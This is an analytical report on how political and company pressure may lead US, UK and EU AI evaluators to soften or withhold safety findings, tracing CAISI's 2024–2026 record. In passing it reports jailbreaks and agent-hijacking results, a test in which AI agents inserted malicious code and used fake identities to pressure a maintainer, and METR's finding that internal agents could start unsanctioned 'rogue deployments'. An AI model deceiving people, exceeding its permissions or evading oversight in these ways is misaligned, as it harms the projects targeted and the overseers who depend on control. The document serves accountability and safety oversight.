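# Political insecurity and the candor of government AI safety evaluators

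## What government AI evaluators report, and who can stop a report

A government AI evaluator is a state body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards that should make a model refuse such requests. Most evaluators cannot block a release. They matter because of what they tell the company that built the model, ministers and security agencies, and the public. But politicians can dismiss an evaluator's head or cut its budget, and companies can stop giving it access to their models. If that insecurity leads officials to soften or withhold bad news, a government may go on believing that a model is safe after its own testers have learned otherwise.

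Most of the evidence on government AI evaluators concerns two bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release but is not a regulator.

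### How a test works

An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out the request. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also asks for a version that complies with every request, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular technical talks with the company before and during the test.

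An evaluator needs nobody's permission to test a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone can download them. The Chinese models that CAISI has publicly assessed in 2026 either had published weights or were about to have them.

UK AISI first tests a model with automated question sets and computer tasks, which takes one to two weeks including the write-up. If the results look worrying, staff add manual work and bring in experts who try to get around the safeguards. The most serious cases can take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. The institute aims to report to the developer before launch. It also shares its findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In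 the United States, CAISI convenes a taskforce of experts from several agencies, through which government evaluators give feedback.

Neither body decides what happens after it reports its findings. The AI Safety Institute (2024) stated that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and that its tests could not show a system to be "safe." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. An evaluator without powers can influence decisions only through its reports, so a loss of candor weakens it more than it would weaken a regulator.

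### What candor consists of

Candor means reporting a troubling finding accurately, in time, and to those who could act on it, including the public where that is safe. Officials who meet all but one of these conditions can still leave people uninformed.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which would let anyone download the model. On July 23, four days before that deadline, the British and American government evaluators publicly released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

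The summary opens with the finding that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the best models on cyber tests. Further down, the evaluators report that in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 completed an entire 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it a way in. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the summary would be less worried than someone who read to the end.

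A report can be delayed without anyone trying to hide it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. Nothing suggests a motive for the delay, and the model had been public since June. For an unreleased model, though, a nine-day delay could mean that a warning comes after the launch instead of before it.

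Telling only the developer about a flaw may be enough when the developer can fix it before release, but not when others need to protect themselves. UK AISI told a wider audience after an incident in its own testing in July 2026. AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that the institute named the models, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The disclosure was awkward for the institute and for the two companies, whose cooperation it needs.

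### From the test to a public page

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model three weeks before launch. A tester finds that a user who claims to be a hospital's security auditor can persuade the model to ignore its safeguards, and that the model then breaks into a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. Several people can block or soften the report of this finding before any hospital reads it.

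The tester is the first person who can stop a report. At UK AISI, a worrying result in the quick tests triggers slower ones, so a tester who judges the result unremarkable ends the testing there. The institute also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. That is sound science, but it also gives a tester who never asked for the slower tests a respectable reason to word the finding weakly. However, staff write and approve a draft report, including the form of its headline claims, before the model arrives. Anyone inside who later waters down the wording has to depart from that draft, though the public cannot see it.

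The head of the evaluator can ask for another round of tests, which may have the same effect as a refusal when three weeks remain. The head can also send the finding only to the developer, or replace "hospital" with "certain simulated environments."

The parent department controls the evaluator's budget and often its website. In the United States, the parent is NIST and, above it, the Commerce Department. Officials there can hold a report for review or publish it without an announcement. The head of the evaluator can normally at least argue with them, but the separation between CAISI and its parent had partly disappeared by November 2026, when the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

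Other agencies may also have a say in what gets published. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. If officials moved the hospital test into the classified process, CAISI would probably no longer decide whether to publish the results.

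The president's or prime minister's office can overrule everyone below it. It can block publication, as Trump administration officials reportedly did with CAISI's model reviews in June 2026, or just ask to see drafts. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, and that critics feared for the independence of its findings. Being close to that office can also help an evaluator. UK AISI's chief technology officer is the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute has a way to raise a finding with the prime minister's office even if a department is reluctant.

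The developer can also affect what gets reported, both before and after the test. It chooses which version of the model to lend and for how long. After the test, it can dispute the result, or fix the flaw and argue that a report would describe a weakness that no longer exists. It also writes the system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. An outsider cannot tell from this whether CAISI found nothing, told the companies something they left out, or kept its results inside government.

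### Four reasons for silence

Suppose the evaluator never publishes a page about the hospital network. The reason may be self-censorship, meaning that someone withheld or softened the finding without being ordered to, because they expected a penalty for reporting it. It may be ordered non-publication, meaning that a superior authority forbade the release. The evaluator may also be protecting the public, since a full account of how to bypass the model's safeguards with prompts would show others how to do it. Or the evaluator may have promised the company confidentiality in return for access.

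Official statements often don't distinguish between the reasons for withholding results. In 2024 the UK institute announced that it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This rule covers both a company's trade secrets and a method for making a pathogen, so a reader who finds a result missing cannot tell which reason applied. Some of the secrecy has a technical purpose. The institute keeps its test methods confidential so that nobody can game them. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes an agreement between CAISI and a nonprofit to study ways of testing models when the data, the model or the test itself must stay private.

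Records and patterns can separate the explanations, where anyone can get at them.

| Reason for silence | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Drafts grow milder with no instruction on file; staff describe the fear in confidence; wording is softer when the subject is politically sensitive, for the same test scores |
| Ordered non-publication | A written or witnessed instruction; reports stop on one date, reassuring ones included |
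| Protection of the public | The conclusion appears and only the dangerous detail is missing; people with clearance receive the full version |
| Confidentiality promised to a company | A clause in the access agreement; silence covers that company's models and ends when the clause allows |

A real case can fall into more than one of these categories. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the June 2026 halt as an order to pause public reports while the administration carried out the president's new security order. The account relies on a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources. If the account is right, the evaluators were ordered to stay silent, and the people who gave the order could also cite national security. Readers can test that justification by checking whether it covers everything that was withheld. If the details are dangerous,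 that justifies removing them, but it does not obviously justify withholding the conclusion that a safeguard failed.

NIST's list of publications includes several assessments of Chinese models from after June, along with testing guidance such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The assessments don't prove candor, because the flaws of a Chinese model are welcome news in Washington, and CAISI can test a downloadable model without promising its maker anything. An office could produce the same list if it censored itself about American companies, was under orders to stay silent about them, or was bound by contract to them.

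The reason for an omission can be unclear even when the missing results concern Chinese models. The administration's AI plan told CAISI to publish, "as appropriate," evaluations of whether such models repeat Communist Party talking points. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce secretary that these results reportedly no longer appeared in CAISI's latest evaluations. Two of the four reasons look unlikely here, because publishing a chatbot's political opinions would not help anyone build a weapon, and an evaluator owes little confidentiality to the maker of a freely downloadable model. An order or self-censorship could explain the omission, but CAISI may also not have run the tests. According to the Kimi K3 report, the way the company hosted the model had limited the evaluators to a selection of cyber tests.

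### What makes an evaluator insecure

Three kinds of insecurity could push officials toward silence. One is missing or temporary leadership. An acting official holds a post without a permanent appointment and may have less standing to defend an unwelcome report. When NIST (2025) presented its leadership to an advisory committee in June 2025, seven of the eight people it named were acting officials, including the director, the chief counsel and the chief financial officer.

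A government can also punish an evaluator politically by dismissing its head, cutting its budget or handing its work to another agency. In April 2026, the White House dismissed a CAISI director who had been in the post for four days. CAISI is more exposed than most evaluators because, as Transformer pointed out, no statute sets out its responsibilities. A permanent head can be as exposed as an acting one, so studies that measure only vacancies will miss some of this risk.

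Evaluators also depend on voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may lawfully refuse or end. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI credits its results partly to non-public tools and safeguard details that companies chose to share. This dependence exposes evaluators to pressure from companies, especially over findings about models they cannot access any other way. Politics can also affect these agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit its own directives.

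Successful suppression leaves no trace, which limits all the evidence on these pressures. If the tester in the invented case had ignored the first result, there would be no draft to compare, no order to leak and no gap on the website, because nobody outside would know that a test had found anything. The known cases are those in which suppression failed, usually because someone talked or a legislator noticed that reports had stopped. Orders are more likely to become known this way than self-censorship, since at least two people know about an order. A count of known cases therefore tends to understate self-censorship, and it could fall either because officials had become more candid or because they had learned to keep quiet earlier.

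## The record of the US evaluator, 2024 to 2026

In early 2025, NIST withheld a finished report on the weaknesses of AI systems. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly ordered CAISI to stop issuing reports on the models it reviewed. Official documents record many of the dates, appointments and publications around both events, but almost everything about motive comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

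### The red-teaming report that NIST kept back

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses before an attacker does. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, based on an investigation by WIRED magazine.

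The teams worked from AI 600-1, NIST's framework of AI risks, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Attackers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. Some of the framework's categories were also reportedly too vague to use, so a full account would have embarrassed NIST as well as the companies.

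NIST never published the report. *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, confirmed this. It was written by a participant, who noted that the date was January 2025 and said readers could draw their own conclusions. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the makers of the systems probably learned about the flaws, but other organizations that used Llama had no report to consult.

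Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 gives this suspicion some support, because it called for removing both that phrase and "misinformation" from NIST's framework. But the plan also called for the kind of red-teaming that the teams had done. The Decoder reported that NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

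If WIRED's sources are right, this is the clearest case of self-censorship in the American record, because NIST would have been guessing what a new government would dislike before that government had asked for anything. But no internal message or draft is public, and a superior at NIST or the Commerce Department may have told the staff who wrote the report to drop it. They would then have been following an order, even if the superior acted out of fear. The former employee's remark suggests that a change of president can't be the whole explanation.

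### Departures, threatened layoffs and a new name

The evaluator, then still called the AI Safety Institute, lost its leadership in early 2025. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run a private standards body, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting probationary workers, who are typically in their first year. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were probationary.

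The day before those reports, the Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as Commerce secretary, the post that oversees NIST. He had sounded friendlier at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's AI scientists and backed its approach of setting standards rather than rules.

The institute survived, and Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI would still check that commercial systems were secure, but it would also "enhance" American innovation. Many expected it to turn from safety to faster development, but Axios later noted that it went on testing models.

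No one has reported that the institute suppressed a test result during these months. Its staff had good reason to worry about their jobs, but there is no public evidence of how the worry affected their reports.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring paperwork and induction. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer, however, reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of dislike for Anthropic.

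Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns's past employment at Anthropic is therefore a likelier reason for the removal than anything CAISI had found. Nobody has reported that a CAISI director lost the job over a test result, as the head of NIST's predecessor nearly did in the battery additive affair of 1953. Still, a successor could reasonably conclude that the job depended on political favor.

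That successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department's spokesman had announced that Fall would be "the next Director," without describing the appointment as temporary.

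Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not announced one by early December. Raman is less exposed than most acting officials, because he would still run NIST if he lost the temporary post.

### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first voluntary agreements in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated these and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release and do related research.

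The same month, according to Transformer, the department removed without explanation a section of its website that described the agreements with the three new companies. The removal made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies and the government had agreed to, but it did not by itself end the agreements. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models.

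### The June 2026 halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also put the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of its classified testing process. They would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

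A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The Journal's unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's summary. The sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort."

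The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The concern had some basis, because Anthropic had first given Mythos to only about 40 organizations due to its hacking abilities, and a detailed report on what such a model can break into could help an attacker choose targets. But Anthropic released a version with more safeguards to the public in the week of the Journal's story, so any attacker could already learn that the model was powerful. A pause on all public reviews would also cover results that wouldn't help an attacker, such as a low score.

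Rivalry inside the government may have contributed to the halt. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If so, the halt may have had more to do with who spoke for the government than with the testers' findings. No account links the halt to a particular result.

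The first public objection from Congress came from the president's own party. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible," arguing that open findings help researchers and companies. He relied on the Journal's story, so his letter is not independent evidence that the order existed. He also praised CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which were the easiest to defend in Washington, for comparing those models with American ones and helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms."

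Those reports resumed first, with NIST releasing the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July. The administration has not said whether it lifted the pause, made exceptions or never meant it to cover Chinese models. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that said CAISI "has stopped publishing its research." That is too broad for the period since June, though it may be accurate for assessments of American models.

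### Questions and refusals

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain systems. Khanna's letter that month was narrower and concerned the missing results on Communist Party talking points.

It is not clear that the companies were responsible for the silence. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's story, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. But a company can support more funding for an evaluator and still not want it to publish flaws in the company's models.

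The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warned that the government might enforce the framework as if it were mandatory, because officials had already tried to restrict advanced models through the supply chain designation and export controls. Companies that fear such measures may feel they have little choice but to give access. Without the text, outsiders cannot see what the framework lets evaluators publish.

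The Protect Democracy Project, another nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In late October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, declined to produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is better documented than the June halt because reporters saw the letter, but it concerned documents about the framework, not CAISI's test reports.

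### Closer to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It cited a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately commented.

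The department chose Fall over Burns in April, six months before October. If the Commerce official is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI, at the Commerce secretary's invitation, when he reportedly helped to halt its reports in June. The order would then have come from one of CAISI's own managers, but the halt would still count as ordered non-publication.

In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in which CAISI reported informally to a White House office. The story's two sources, both former officials, asked for anonymity to protect people who still worked at CAISI. Critics worried that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

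Others argued that staff who worked closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Earlier in the year, CAISI had lacked influence over an important decision, and even a frank evaluator is not much use if nobody consults it. The government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the tests had little effect on it.

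A White House reporting line could therefore help warnings reach people who can act on them while making the public less likely to hear them. It could also threaten candor inside government, because a president's staff may want test results that support a decision they have already made. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding for this purpose, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if the full results stayed in government.

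### What CAISI published

CAISI's best-known reports compare Chinese models with American ones. The first, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on September 30, 2025, and described security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download.

CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released in November 2025, on cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST reported that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

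The second major DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), came out on May 1, 2026, and put the model about eight months behind the best American ones. Digital Today (2026) reported that the evaluation used nine benchmarks, or standardized tests, in five areas. CAISI combined the results into one measure of ability and tracked each country's best publicly released models over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which gives the eight-month gap. The model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

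The eight-month figure measures ability, not safety, which also depends on a model's safeguards. A model that is eight months behind can still be dangerous if its safeguards are weak. The comparison also leaves out unreleased American models, some of which CAISI had tested under its agreements.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 had more to do with danger. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software vulnerability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. These results also show that American models are much better at breaking into software, though coverage presented them as a Chinese shortfall.

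CAISI's other publications are less tied to China. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* came out of a contest that CAISI held with the security company Gray Swan and other partners to find new attacks on AI models and their defenses. On November 24, 2026, more than two weeks after the Associated Press story, NIST asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much help AI gives a user. The comment period runs until February 22.

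In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. The finding is unwelcome news about safeguards across the industry, but Scale announced it, and FedScoop's account gives overall results without saying which models did worst.

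### Whether only Chinese flaws become public

CAISI has published results on American models as well as Chinese ones. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the developers' agreements did not prevent publication then. The later reports on Chinese models also use American models as the standard of comparison and include results on their cyber abilities.

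The CAISI assessments of single models described above, from September 2025 on, are all of Chinese models. They show that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but not how a named American model's safeguards held up under the same tests, which is the kind of finding that would most annoy an American company.

Developers have published some of these findings themselves. CyberScoop reported that government-linked testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 revealed a serious flaw. Researchers combined software vulnerabilities with a known method of hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. Anthropic also described work with American and British government researchers. So awkward results about American models have reached the public, but through the companies, which decide what to disclose.

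In 2025, companies described flaws that government testers had found, including CAISI's discoveries. The 2026 system cards that Transformer looked at credited flaws to UK AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have been told to keep its findings inside government. But UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so it may have found more. The pattern is also based on only a few system cards, and a company may leave out a flaw that it fixed before release.

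A better test would compare reports on American and Chinese models that performed similarly, written by the same staff under the same publication rules. CAISI has not published enough reports for this comparison. The difference in access alone could cause most of the imbalance, since a developer that shares an unreleased model can ask for confidentiality, while DeepSeek cannot.

CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 Pro report about a week after the news of Burns's removal, and two more assessments in the month Fall resigned. In this small record, CAISI kept publishing on Chinese models despite changes of leadership, while the reported order to stop its other reports came even though Fall was still director.

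### Money and the bills in Congress

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, a third of it temporary. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and CAISI is spreading a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, over two years. The loan explains most of the disagreement between published budget figures. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation and gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 and says that the British institute has almost six times as much.

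The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would make CAISI's position more secure by writing its current work into law and authorizing $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business could conflict with safety.

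Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the larger Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organizations to audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. As of July, the representatives had not introduced the bill. It had lost most of its Democratic support over a provision to override state AI laws, and they were trying to pass parts of it separately.

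A law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI or quietly hand its work to others. It would do less to protect a particular report. Transformer's description of the bills mentions no duty to publish findings and no protection for the director against dismissal. An official could still order a statutory agency to hold back a result unless the law prohibited it. More money might even make staff more cautious, if they came to depend on annual increases from politicians who disliked bad news.

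### How the episodes sort

Only one episode looks like self-censorship, and only one looks like an order to withhold test results. The claims about the motive in the first case and the order in the second come from unnamed sources.

| Episode | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's red-teaming report, early 2025 | Probably self-censorship | A participant confirms that NIST never published it; unnamed sources say NIST feared a clash with the new administration |
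| Departures and threatened layoffs, early 2025 | Unknown | Nobody has identified a finding that staff withheld |
| Removal of Burns and resignation of Fall, 2026 | Unknown | Officials confirm the changes; no account ties either one to a test result |
| Pause in public model reviews, June 2026 | Ordered non-publication | Unnamed sources describe the order and name Cairncross; the White House did not deny it |
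| Missing results on Communist Party talking points | Unknown | CAISI may not have run the tests |
| No flaws credited to CAISI in three models' system cards, 2026 | Unknown | The companies chose what to include |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Former officials describe the arrangement, but no altered or withheld finding |

This classification excludes the deleted web page on the agreements and the refused records, because neither was a test finding. Their absence makes the unknown cases harder to settle. The terms of the agreements could show whether a company's right to confidentiality explains a missing report, and the framework could show who now decides what CAISI may publish.

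## The UK institute, the EU office and outside evaluators

CAISI depends on both politicians and companies, so its record alone can't show which dependence explains its silence about American models. Other evaluators face a different mix of pressures. UK AISI also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, but its leadership has been steadier. The European Union's AI Office can demand access by law. Nonprofit evaluators don't answer to a minister, but they need the goodwill of the companies they assess.

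### UK AISI's place in government

Conservative ministers set up the institute in November 2023 without a statute, so a later government could close it without asking Parliament. Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024.

ABC News and Transformer have compared the AI Security Institute's budget with CAISI's, and their comparisons imply that the UK institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also lists more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

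The UK institute has also had a temporary head. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott, becoming interim director. The institute confirmed the change only after a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN (2026) reported that the government named Henry de Zoete as director in August 2026 and that Beaumont returned to GCHQ.

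UK AISI is also close to politicians. De Zoete is a longtime government adviser who helped found the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, splits her time between the institute and the prime minister's office. Critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House worry about similar closeness there, so closeness alone can't explain why the two bodies publish such different amounts.

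### What UK AISI publishes

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from two years of testing. Testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they tried. But safeguards were improving: experts needed about ten minutes to find such a method for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute did not name the two models, so readers could not tell from the report which company had the weaker safeguards.

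In April 2026 the UK institute published results for named American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. The companies may not have minded these results. Anthropic had already publicized Mythos's hacking abilities, and a high score also shows customers that a product is capable.

Failed safeguards are more embarrassing. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The company also disclosed that it then changed the safeguards, but that a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented the institute from checking the final result.

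In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant." For its o3 model, it had given outside testers early versions and final candidates, and it named the British and American institutes among its testers. If OpenAI had left out a result, only the testers could have revealed the omission.

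UK AISI is not known to have published a troubling finding about a named model against the developer's wishes. Its disclosure of the July 2026 malicious-code incident, which named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, comes closest, but nothing indicates that either company objected. Developers may have accepted everything the institute wanted to publish, or it may have avoided findings they would oppose. Its record shows that it will publish awkward results when a company cooperates or acquiesces, but outsiders don't know what it would do if a company threatened to end its access.

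### The EU AI Office's power to demand access

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, gives the European Commission the right to examine general-purpose AI models offered in Europe. The Commission, the EU's executive, uses this right through its AI Office.

The EU office can first ask a developer for documents, including its own test results. If these don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

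Developers' duties for general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the office has compelled an evaluation or fined a developer since those powers began, so for now the office is more useful as a legal comparison than a practical one.

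A right of access also doesn't guarantee public findings. The Act protects trade secrets and doesn't require the office to publish its evaluations. The office is part of the Commission, whose leaders also negotiate trade with the United States. Even if a developer couldn't refuse a test, those leaders could withhold the results to avoid a dispute over an American model.

### METR's changing terms

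METR is an American nonprofit that measures the abilities and dangers of AI models. It relies on donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. No politician can dismiss its head, but it can't examine unreleased models or internal records without a company's consent.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then a public one that disclosed only the confidential facts the companies had approved. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to stop.

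The companies had no right to block the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required their approval. But until a company had approved its disclosures, it could leave without any announcement, for example because it disliked how the assessment was going, and the public might never have learned that it had taken part. Companies could also remove confidential facts, and METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

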